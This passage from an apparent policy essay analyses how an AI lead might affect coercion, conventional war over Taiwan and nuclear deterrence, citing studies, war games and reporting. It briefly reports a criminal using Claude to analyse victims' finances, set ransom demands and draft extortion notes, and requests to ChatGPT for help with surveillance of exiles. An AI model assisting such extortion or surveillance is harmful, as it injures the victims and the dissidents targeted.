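| Situation | $p$ | $q$ | $H$ | $(p-q) \times H$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat and believable promise | 50% | 10% | $10 billion | $4 billion | Yield |
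| Victim doubts the promise | 50% | 30% | $10 billion | $2 billion | Refuse |
| Stronger threat, much weaker promise | 90% | 70% | $10 billion | $2 billion | Refuse |
| Twice the harm, doubtful promise | 50% | 30% | $20 billion | $4 billion | Yield |
| Harm is certain either way | 100% | 100% | $20 billion | Nothing | Refuse |

Lowering $q$ by ten percentage points helps the coercer exactly as much as raising $p$ by ten. Greater power to hurt can make up for a doubtful promise, but it achieves nothing if the victim expects to suffer whether or not it complies.

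Real governments don't calculate this neatly, and $C$ includes costs hard to put in dollars, such as humiliation and the risk of inviting more demands. The threat itself can raise those costs. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang examine cases in which threats seem to have made the target more determined, and suggest that concern for honour and reputation may explain why.

### Why power weakens a promise

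A stronger state can carry out its threats more easily, but it can also make new demands after its target gives in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans for advice on an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. When participants read that China was militarily superior in the region, their belief that it would act on its threat rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their belief that it would leave American forces alone if Washington gave in fell by about 0.2 points.

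Participants who also read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam were about 13% less willing to resist than those who read that China had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Power helped China on balance in this experiment, but participants were unsure at the start whether China would carry out the threat. If they had already been certain, extra power could only have weakened the promise.

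Real disputes over nuclear programmes show the same problem. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes how Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes in the 1990s without ever fully admitting what it had done. Saddam Hussein came to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions, which in the formula means that $q$ had risen to equal $p$. He told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose defiance.

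Promises can also succeed where threats alone might fail. Pauly argues in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, that President Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba did more to end the 1962 missile crisis than the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev was ready to accept the pledge alone.

### The American nuclear monopoly

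Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. Even this technological lead did not easily make other countries obey the United States.

Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week. Even then, Japan first offered to surrender only if the emperor kept his authority.

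The United States gained very little from its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union. Stalin imposed communist governments across eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The historian David Holloway notes that President Truman never explicitly threatened Moscow with nuclear weapons. Truman came closest when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis, but those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year.

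The formula suggests why. The chance that Truman would use the bomb over Poland or Czechoslovakia was small, partly because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Stalin also had much to lose by conceding, because he saw eastern Europe as protection against another invasion. The monopoly may have been more useful for deterrence. Soviet forces didn't shoot down planes in the Berlin airlift, for example, though nobody can prove that the bomb was the reason.

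### How often threats win concessions

The monopoly fits a wider pattern. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states. In their later book, states with nuclear weapons got their way 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things and that using them to punish people would have severe consequences for the attacker, so few victims believe a state would use them to win an ordinary dispute.

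Success rates can mislead, however, because strong states may demand more. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva imagines strong states demanding 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states demanding 30%. If each succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. Matthew Kroenig, in a rival study he defended on the same blog, looked at who won crises rather than whether threats worked, and found that nuclear superiority helped. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* points out that the results can also depend on which country researchers code as the challenger, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

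*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) raises the objection most relevant to AI. Governments usually know who is stronger before a crisis begins, and those that expect to lose avoid it. The crises that do happen are therefore fairly even contests, whatever the value of superior weapons. A large advantage should help much more when it takes the victim by surprise, because the victim had no chance to avoid the crisis. A sudden lead in AI could be such a surprise.

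Economic sanctions have a similar record, although researchers disagree about what counts as success. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 cases from the twentieth century and judged 34% at least partly successful. In 1997, Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of their list, with 115 cases, and accepted only five of its 40 successes. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded. Both counts can miss cases where the target gave in to the threat of sanctions before any were imposed.

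Cyber operations succeed less often. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied 192 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only about one in 20 seemed to produce a concession.

| What researchers counted | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compellent threats, across five studies | About 35% | Biddle |
| American threats, by three different counts | 18%, 29% or 31% | Pauly |
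| Threats by a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 16% | Arms Control Association |
| Economic sanctions | 34%, or under 5% on a stricter test | Hufbauer and colleagues; Pape |
| Cyber operations between rivals | About 5% | Valeriano and colleagues |

The cyber figure overstates how often coercion fails, since many of those operations were for spying or sabotage and came with no demand. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is a better test of coercion. Pauly describes the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which hackers linked to North Korea locked about 230,000 computers and asked for $300 to $600 each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. The threat was credible because the files were already locked, but the hackers gave victims no good reason to think that paying would unlock them.

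### China's rare-earth controls

Beijing's most effective recent use of coercion relied on rare earths, not AI. In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. They go into magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Within weeks car makers were running short, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. In June, Washington agreed to lift new restrictions on selling China chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, and Beijing agreed to approve more exports of rare earths.

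In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed control over some goods that foreign companies make with Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping at the end of the month and reached a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States halved a 20% tariff that it had linked to fentanyl and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. It also suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to firms at least half-owned by blacklisted companies.

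The ownership rule was China's most striking gain, because American officials had long insisted that technology controls were a matter of national security and not open to bargaining. The victory was incomplete, though, because China also made concessions under threat and the United States kept its ban on selling China Nvidia's best chips.

The truce has also become shorter. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November Beijing renewed the suspension for only two months, to January 10, 2027. A separate suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony runs to January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The licensing system introduced in April 2025 has stayed in force throughout. Short extensions keep up the pressure during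 trade talks, but they also make $q$ high. American companies have seen their government make concessions and still don't know whether they will be able to get magnets in February.

That uncertainty gives the United States a strong reason to escape the threat. In 2025 the Pentagon put $400 million into MP Materials, the main American producer of rare earths, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan's experience suggests escaping will take time. After China cut off Japan's supplies during a dispute in 2010, Japan needed about a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90% to around 60%.

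### Weaponized interdependence

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* gives a general account of this kind of power. Networks that carry money, data or goods tend to grow around a few hubs, since new users prefer to join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

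Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions. The episode showed that American threats were powerful and that yielding to them brought only temporary relief.

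A hosted AI service could produce both effects at once, but a downloaded open-weight model produces neither. On this theory, China gains less leverage from its popular open models than one might expect from their download figures. It would gain much more if ministries, banks and hospitals abroad sent their work to Chinese servers. For now, most AI hubs, including the leading hosted models and the dominant chip designer, are American.

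### What better AI would add

Superior AI could let a state make threats small enough to suit minor disputes. Nuclear weapons are too destructive to threaten in a dispute over fishing rights, but a state with better hacking systems could threaten to close one port for a day or a tax office for a week. Carrying out a small threat also does less harm to the state that made it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats are hard to believe because acting on them usually hurts the threatener as well, so reducing that harm should make them more believable. The drawback, according to some scholars whom Cebul and colleagues discuss, is that a threat the coercer could carry out with little harm to itself is weak evidence of how much it cares about the dispute.

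AI could also help a coercer understand its victims. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies. Claude examined the victims' finances, suggested how much to demand and wrote a ransom note for each one. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic didn't disclose how many victims paid. A state could similarly use AI to search a government's stolen emails for what each minister fears and which concession they would find easiest to make. Better surveillance would also show whether the victim had complied, so the coercer would be less likely to punish it by mistake.

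Digital harm can be easier to stop than physical harm. A hacker can sometimes restore a locked network within hours, whereas nobody can undo a bombing. This makes a promise to stop more practical, which could lower $q$. But the hacker could lock the network again just as quickly, so the victim would still need a reason to believe the hacker won't do so. A country with overwhelming AI would find it hardest to provide such a reason. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that its past behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do with so much more power, and that its leaders or their aims could change.

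AI may change coercion most by increasing the number of threats. Suppose that a concession is worth $2 million to a coercer and one threat in five succeeds. If each threat costs $1 million to prepare, the coercer loses $600,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000, the coercer gains $300,000 on average at the same success rate. Coercers could then profit from threatening towns, companies and small countries that are not worth threatening today, even if most of the threats failed.

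### Secret weapons make poor threats

Schelling's account of coercion requires the victim to know what the coercer wants and what will happen if the victim refuses. This is a problem for a state whose best weapon is secret access to the victim's computers, because the victim can close the access if the state describes it and may not believe the threat if the state stays vague.

In the power grid example, suppose the rival proves its threat by switching off one substation. The victim searches its networks and removes 70% of the rival's access, so the harm it faces falls from $10 billion to $3 billion. With $p$ at 50% and $q$ at 10%, yielding now saves $1.2 billion and still costs $3 billion, so the victim should refuse. An AI lead would matter here if it let the rival break in again faster than the victim could repair its systems, because the rival could then maintain the threat even after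 revealing its access.

Hinting at a threat is a possible compromise between making it openly and staying silent. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. American officials who attended took it as a warning. Washington still approved about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025. The hint may have been meant to influence a different decision, whether to fight for the island, and nobody will know whether it worked unless Washington faces that decision.

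### Files on politicians

An individual can be easier to coerce than a government, because most of the harm from giving in may fall on other people. A minister who drops an inquiry to hide an affair loses little personally, so $C$ in the formula is small, although the country may lose a great deal.

Blackmail victims have less reason to comply because the blackmailer can always keep a copy of the material and threaten them again. In 2024 the British MP William Wragg admitted giving colleagues' phone numbers to a man from a dating app who had compromising material on him. Several people in Westminster then received flirtatious messages from strangers, some with explicit images. Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign state was involved, and the scheme required no advanced AI. But it did get an MP to comply, and the blackmailer used the phone numbers to look for new victims.

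GoLaxy, the Beijing company whose internal documents leaked, had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. This shows an interest in American politicians, but it isn't evidence of blackmail, which requires secrets. Much of what goes into such profiles is public, and a propagandist would collect the same information to decide whom to persuade. It would be more worrying if China combined these profiles with private material, such as the calls that Salt Typhoon could listen to, and used AI to search for something damaging. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

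AI can also manufacture the damaging material. A fake video might frighten a politician who doubts that voters would believe a denial. But as people learn that videos can be fake, politicians can more easily dismiss real ones, which reduces the harm a blackmailer can threaten. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before convincing fakes were common, so denials of video may work better now.

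### Surveillance and intimidation of exiles

People who have fled an authoritarian state are the most exposed to coercion, because the state often still controls their relatives, property and passports. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 1,219 incidents of physical repression across borders between 2014 and 2024, including assassinations, kidnappings, assaults and deportations. China was responsible for about a fifth of them, more than any other country. Threats are far more common than violence and much harder to count. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted, and about half said that officials had pressured their families at home.

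OpenAI has found several attempts to use its models for surveillance. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. The operators claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in Western countries, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone was using it. In October 2025 the company described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system.

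In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against critics abroad. According to those reports, operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States, forged court documents to get a critic's social media account removed, and spread a fake obituary of another dissident. OpenAI matched some of these claims to real activity online, and rumours of that dissident's death had circulated in 2023. ChatGPT's role was mostly to polish accounts of what people had already done.

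It is hard to measure whether such intimidation works. Researchers can interview an exile who kept protesting after the police visited their parents, but they are much less likely to meet one who quietly stopped, and that person may not want to talk.

China can already intimidate critics abroad without the world's best AI. Its open models can translate and summarise posts and draft threats, and police officers put pressure on relatives. But those officers have to know whom to visit. At present, someone who attends one demonstration in Berlin or likes a banned video has a good chance of escaping notice. Systems that could, with little effort, identify people in a crowd, link them to anonymous accounts and find their families in China would take away most of that protection.

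## AI and defeat in a conventional war

A rival that can't get what it wants by threats may fight for it. In a conventional war, fought without nuclear weapons, the rival could attack a democracy's own territory, defeat its forces abroad or conquer a partner the democracy had meant to protect. These outcomes are very different. If China conquered Taiwan, about 23 million people would lose their democracy. The United States would lose a partner, perhaps thousands of troops and much of its influence in Asia, but Americans would still elect their own government.

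| Democracy | Attack on its territory | Defeat of its forces abroad | Loss of a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Invasion very unlikely; strikes on bases possible | Plausible in the western Pacific | Plausible, with Taiwan the main case |
| Taiwan | Plausible | Hardly applies, as its forces are at home | Would matter most if the United States stayed out |
| Japan | Plausible, above all strikes on bases that Americans use | Plausible near Taiwan | Plausible |
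| European states near Russia | Plausible, especially a limited attack | Less likely | Plausible, with Ukraine the main case |

Taiwan faces the widest range of attacks. *Costly Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, lists a full invasion, a trade blockade and a limited attack on outlying islands among China's options. To invade the American mainland, even with better AI, a Chinese army would have to cross the Pacific in ships that American submarines and aircraft could sink. Amodei's warning of military domination is therefore much more plausible for Taiwan than for the United States, at least in a conventional war.

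### What AI does for an army

Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that he divides military AI into insight, autonomy and decision support. Insight means finding things, such as Russian tanks in thousands of satellite images. Autonomy lets a drone steer itself when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Decision support combines phone records, radar and images into one picture of the battlefield and helps commanders decide how to respond.

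Much of the time AI saves is in choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the American military does this. A commander asks for options, and intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with available weapons, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for each unit. AI can speed up most of these steps.

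Armies can also use AI for less visible work, such as predicting which parts will break, delivering fuel and ammunition faster, translating intercepted messages and generating training exercises. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports that the agency that supplies the American armed forces has more than 200 uses for AI, at various stages of deployment.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a targeting system that included Claude and was built by the software company Palantir. This account comes from a Washington Post report that relied on unnamed sources, as summarised in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Experts cited by RTÉ said the first day was roughly twice the scale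 of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. After 38 days, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to White House figures cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

It isn't clear how much of this was due to Claude. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and makes the system easier to use. Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had any language model. So the claim that Claude picked 1,000 targets in a day is probably wrong, though Claude may well have helped people get through the list faster.

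Nobody has shown how many targets the military could have struck without AI. It struck about half as many on the first day in Iraq, 23 years earlier, but AI is only one of the things that have changed since then. Intelligence officers also start building target databases before a war, so the first day of this one drew on earlier work. After that day, the average fell to about 320 targets a day. American forces may have been running out of good targets, or of weapons and aircraft ready to strike them, and listing targets faster would not have solved either problem.

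The campaign also showed how speed can spread a mistake. On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed it as part of one. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

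Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that sources blamed people rather than AI for the strike. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site and some staff had trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true. People failed to correct the record, and the software then passed the error on so quickly that nobody caught it. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and outsiders don't know how carefully people checked each target.

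The strikes did not bring a quick, clear victory. In late April, Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war* (2026) called the outcome "far from certain". According to Defense One, Joshi's criticism is that the campaign was excellent at hitting targets but lacked an explanation of how this would achieve the war's aims.

### What the Chinese military is buying

The best public evidence of China's plans comes from tenders, in which its military invites companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so the military seems to have been experimenting. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counteract American satellites. One was for a way to control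 more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The Chinese military also hopes AI advice will make up for weaknesses among its officers.

DeepSeek soon became the Chinese military's favourite model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of military procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period. In a separate search reported by Taipei Times, Reuters found a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

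McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe what some of the units wanted. In August 2025, one asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, for research using both DeepSeek and Qwen.

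A tender suggests that a military unit wants something, but doesn't show that the unit has it or uses it well. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their documents can't establish how widely the Chinese military has adopted AI. Relying on tenders could overstate adoption, because some never result in a purchase, or understate it, because classified purchases don't appear in the documents.

Cheung and Lau report that experts at a Chinese artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too big for small drones and vehicles. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other Chinese evaluators found that response times varied and that the tests were too small to be reliable.

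Remler concluded in June 2026 that Chinese models were good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning but not for wider military use. Large models need more power than most weapons can carry. Running the model on a distant server causes delays that are too long for a fast-moving missile, and jamming or damaged sensors can give the model bad information. Even at headquarters, someone has to connect the model to old software, and commanders have to learn when to trust the model.

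Remler calls these engineering and bureaucratic problems rather than fundamental limits, and expects smaller versions of the best models to fit on more military hardware. His judgment of the models' ability predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is probably out of date. The practical limits will probably last longer, because a more intelligent model doesn't increase a drone's battery capacity.

### Why better models may not win a war

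An army can strike only as many targets as it has weapons for. Early in the Iran war, American forces used more than 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. At about one munition per target, an army with 3,000 missiles that struck 1,000 targets a day would run out in three days, however many more targets its AI could find. Building new missile factories usually takes years. In a long war, China's manufacturing strength might therefore matter more than the quality of its AI models.

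Armies are also slow to adopt new tools. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who spoke to Schneider alongside Joshi, shares Kahl and Mitre's worry that China's military may put AI to use faster. In The Cipher Brief, Aaron Estes says most battlefield AI projects get stuck between a prototype and a system that soldiers trust. These projects need clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who is responsible. Many also depend on remote servers, and an enemy would try to cut the connection. In March the American army announced a project to build AI that works without reliable communications, but it is still at an early stage.

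Anthropic claims that a government could field a new model within weeks. This is most plausible where the model only replaces an older one, but even a replacement can be slow. After the Pentagon banned Claude in a dispute over its terms of use, the military kept using it in Iran while it waited for a substitute. RUSI's analysts write that removing Claude means separating equipment, people and knowledge, which is far more work than unplugging it.

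Drones are better evidence that software can add to an army's strength. Joshi says an average Ukrainian pilot flying a small attack drone hits the target perhaps 15–20% of the time, because the flying is difficult and jamming can cut the signal. Elite pilots manage up to 70–75%. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, the hit rate rises above 80%, and the pilot needs only about 30 minutes of training.

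| Guidance | Hit rate | Drones needed for 100 hits | Hits from 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 17.5% | About 570 | 1,750 |
| Elite pilot | 72.5% | About 140 | 7,250 |
| AI for the final approach | 80% | 125 | 8,000 |

For an army of average pilots, the software is worth as much as having four and a half times as many drones. It also makes pilots who are killed or wounded much easier to replace.

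However, a state doesn't need the world's best language model to get this advantage. The guidance software recognises objects and has to run on a small computer inside the drone. Horowitz expects nearly every army to have cheap, accurate weapons of this kind, in which case the side with more drones gains more from the software. That again favours China, which makes most of the world's small drones. A frontier model might still help programmers update the guidance software faster when the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage. That could give the leader in AI a series of short advantages, though not necessarily a lasting one.

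### A war game over Taiwan

The best-known public study of a Taiwan war is *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. Teams of experts gave orders in turns that each represented three and a half days, and most games covered three to four weeks of fighting. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains that the rules came partly from past military campaigns and partly from estimates of how often each weapon hits.

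The invasion failed in most of the games, but all sides suffered heavy losses. PTS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported that China lost 138 ships and 155 aircraft, with 10,000 soldiers killed. The United States lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other ships, and Japan lost 26 warships and more than 100 aircraft. About 3,200 American troops died in three weeks, nearly half as many as in two decades of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). CSIS puts total troop losses for the United States and its allies in the tens of thousands.

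These results depend on decisions and conditions that AI might or might not change.

| Assumption | What better Chinese AI could change |
|---|---|
| American troops join the fighting at once | Little directly, though higher expected losses might make Washington hesitate |
| American forces can use bases in Japan | Little directly, because Tokyo decides |
| Missiles find and hit ships at the estimated rates | A great deal, if AI improves tracking or defence |
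| Cyberattacks and attacks on satellites have limited effects | Possibly a great deal |
| China has a limited number of landing ships | Very little within a few years |
| The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest | Nothing |

The first two assumptions could outweigh all the others. Taiwan is an island, so the United States couldn't simply send weapons during the war as it has to Ukraine. When the researchers had Taiwan fight alone, China won. The estimates for cyber and space operations are especially uncertain because the researchers had no classified information, as Task & Purpose points out. A Chinese lead in hacking could therefore do more damage than the game suggests.

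Better tracking of American ships is probably the most direct way superior AI would help China at sea, and China has repeatedly sought it in tenders. To hit a ship, a missile crew has to find it, keep track of it until the missile arrives and get the missile past its defences. If the chances of success at these steps were 30%, 50% and 20% (invented figures), each missile would have a 3% chance of hitting, and about 15 out of 500 would hit. If AI raised the chance of finding the ship to 60% and of tracking it to 80%, about 48 would hit.

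American commanders would respond, perhaps by using decoys, turning off their ships' radios and radars, or keeping the ships further away. But ships that are further away can do less to help Taiwan, so China would benefit even if it hit none of them.

Taiwan and its partners can find their targets more easily, because a Chinese invasion fleet has to cross a narrow stretch of water towards an island with few suitable beaches. They are more likely to run short of weapons than to fail to find the fleet. In the game, American forces used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. China could gain at least as much from AI that shot down incoming missiles and drones as from AI that found American ships. If its landing ships survived long enough to keep bringing fresh troops, Taiwan would eventually fall.

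The game covers only an invasion. In a blockade, China would need to stop merchant ships, which are slow and easy to find, so better AI would probably make less difference. The outcome would depend more on how long Taiwan's fuel and food lasted and whether other countries were willing to break the blockade.

### What the war would cost

A war could be an economic disaster for the winner too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP (Insurance Journal, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives the losses by country.

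| Economy | Estimated first-year loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23% |
| China | 11% |
| United States | 6.6% |

Taiwan News reported that an earlier version of the estimate counted lost semiconductor supplies, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and falling financial markets. Nobody can test such a model against a similar war, and the total depends heavily on how long Taiwan's chip factories stay closed. Better military AI could shorten the fighting and reopen shipping routes sooner. It would do little to ease sanctions, and chip factories could stay closed even after a quick Chinese victory if foreign suppliers refused to send parts and materials.

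China would therefore still have strong reasons not to attack, but its leaders would have to recognise them. Dobell writes in *What a Taiwan war would mean* (2026) that China plans for a quick win. According to Foreign Policy's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* (2026), most war games concentrate on the problems that Taiwan and its partners would face in the first days or weeks, and seldom examine how a failed attack would harm China. If a lead in AI convinced Beijing that it could win before American forces arrived in strength, it might attack even if the lead was too small to make that true.

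## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Even if China conquered Taiwan, the United States could still destroy Chinese cities with nuclear weapons. These weapons let a country hurt an enemy that has beaten its army, which limits what any winner can demand. The most serious claim about losing the AI race is that a rival's AI could remove this limit.

According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a state that overcame nuclear deterrence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such a state could get its way over all others and keep that position.

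Winning a war gives a state much less than that. The United States defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003, but it couldn't prevent the insurgency that followed, and it gained no power over Russia or China. The ability to destroy a rival isn't enough either, since Russia and the United States can each destroy the other but neither can give the other orders.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", in which a state's victim can't retaliate, from the lesser "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance could overwhelm its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, but a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate.

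### The argument for a decisive advantage

The argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over AI research, so progress becomes extremely fast.
2. The leading state pulls far ahead of everyone else.
3. Its AI produces weapons or cyberattacks that remove its rivals' second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.
4. The leader dictates terms, including an end to all other advanced AI projects, and so keeps its position.

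*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and collects several versions of it. Bostrom worries that the winner could become a "singleton", a single decision-maker that nobody in the world can challenge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest prediction. He wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could determine the outcome and that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Hendrycks and colleagues say only that AI might produce weapons that could overcome nuclear deterrence, and they want states to stop one another from trying to develop them.

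Self-improving AI doesn't by itself make a lead longer, so the second step is weaker than it looks. But a short lead may be enough if the leader could use it to disarm its rivals before they catch up. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that the jump in military power would have to be very sudden, since rivals could otherwise keep pace or interfere. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI could remove rivals' second-strike capability, and how quickly.

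### Three ways to prevent retaliation

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cut the links that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. They can hide for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. They are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's magnetism, and satellites that look for slight wakes on the surface. But the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings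 of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks, which they move often and hide under netting or in tunnels. A truck is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is, so constant satellite coverage would be a serious threat. The United States keeps all its land-based nuclear missiles in hardened silos whose locations are public, and an attacker would need almost a direct hit on each silo before its missile could launch.

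A single cyberattack on command systems could in theory stop many weapons at once. But the American system consists of more than 250 separate parts, according to the Modern War Institute, and the damage might not last. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, points out that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim restored contact with them. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) recommends isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. A state can also arrange to retaliate without orders from the top. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority down the ranks if an attack cuts off the leadership.

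Missile defence would have to stop only the weapons that survived the first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that AI could make it affordable to keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea from the 1980s that the United States abandoned because of its cost. The targeted state could respond with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon notes that a state could also smuggle in small nuclear bombs, just as smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

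### How close to perfect an attack must be

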